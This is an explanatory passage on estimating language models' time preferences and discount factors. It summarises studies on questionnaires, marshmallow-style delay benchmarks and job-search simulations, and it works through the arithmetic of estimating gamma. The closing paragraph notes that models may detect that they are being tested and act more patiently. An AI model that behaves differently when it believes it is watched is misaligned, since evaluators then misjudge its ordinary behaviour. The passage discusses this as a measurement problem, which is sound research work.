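Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave language models a standard questionnaire about choosing between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. The models' discount rates were three to eight times lower than those of human controls. If the rates are daily and we use the hyperbolic formula from earlier, $100 in 100 days would be worth about $43 today to the people and between $70 and $86 to the models.

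These rates probably don't describe a stable preference. Asking the models to reason step by step made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. In another test, the smaller model needed money within one to five years and had to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. It picked the ten-year option about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones nearly always chose the option that could arrive in time.

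Prompts can change the answers too. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found that two reasoning models chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged thinking about the future. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that when researchers steered several models towards sadness, a better return for waiting didn't consistently make them more likely to wait.

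*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) measured how often a small Google model actually waited for a larger reward. In each of 19,200 runs, the model could eat a marshmallow at any minute for 1 point or wait 20 minutes for 2 points. It waited to the end in 76% of runs. If the points are the whole reward, waiting is worthwhile at the start only when the discount factor γ is above 0.966 per minute.

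A perfectly consistent agent with a constant γ would either eat at once or wait to the end, because the remaining delay keeps getting shorter. The model ate at the start in 12.5% of runs and ate later in another 12%. Noise could explain the later eating, but the effect of the prompt is harder to explain with one reward and one γ. Telling the model it was a child, rather than an adult, multiplied its odds of eating in any given minute by 66. The model was probably acting out what it had learned about children, so an estimate of γ from these runs would describe the character in the prompt.

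In *What Do LLMs Want?* (2025), Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues inferred patience from a simulated job search, in which a model accepts a wage offer or waits for another. They found that some of the models' choices may not fit any consistent preference. Even consistent choices could fit different combinations of discount factor (γ) and reward. Suppose offers are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and an accepted job lasts forever. A searcher with γ = 0.9 who gets nothing while waiting should reject offers below about 63. A searcher with γ = 0.5 who gets about 56 per period while waiting should use the same cutoff.

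### Changing the delay

An analyst can run an AI system thousands of times, reset it to the same starting point, and change one delay at a time. With an open model, the analyst can also read the probability of each token directly, as Buchanan and Foster did, which removes sampling error from single-token choices.

Suppose a program practises 90% of the time when skill arrives one session later and 87.8% when it arrives two sessions later. If skill is the only reward, the log-odds of practising are 2.197 and 1.978. Dividing the second by the first gives γ = 0.9, so two delays are enough to estimate the discount factor without assuming its value. A third delay would test whether the program discounts at a constant rate. This experiment would be hard to run with a person, because skills and habits carry over from one trial to the next.

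The calculation assumes that the reward stays the same when the delay changes. If the new wording alone moves the second practice rate by one percentage point, the estimate of γ becomes about 0.86 or 0.94. More runs with the same wording would not reduce this error. The analyst can try many wordings and see how much the estimate varies. But if a model has no single reward behind its answers, the average over wordings may not describe its behaviour under any of them.

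A model may also suspect that it is being tested, and some models write this in their output. If a model acts more patiently when it suspects a test, the analyst will overestimate its patience in ordinary use. An unusual delay could itself make the model suspect a test, so the analyst could be changing both the delay and the model's suspicion at once. Records of ordinary use would avoid much of this problem, but they seldom contain the same choice at several delays.
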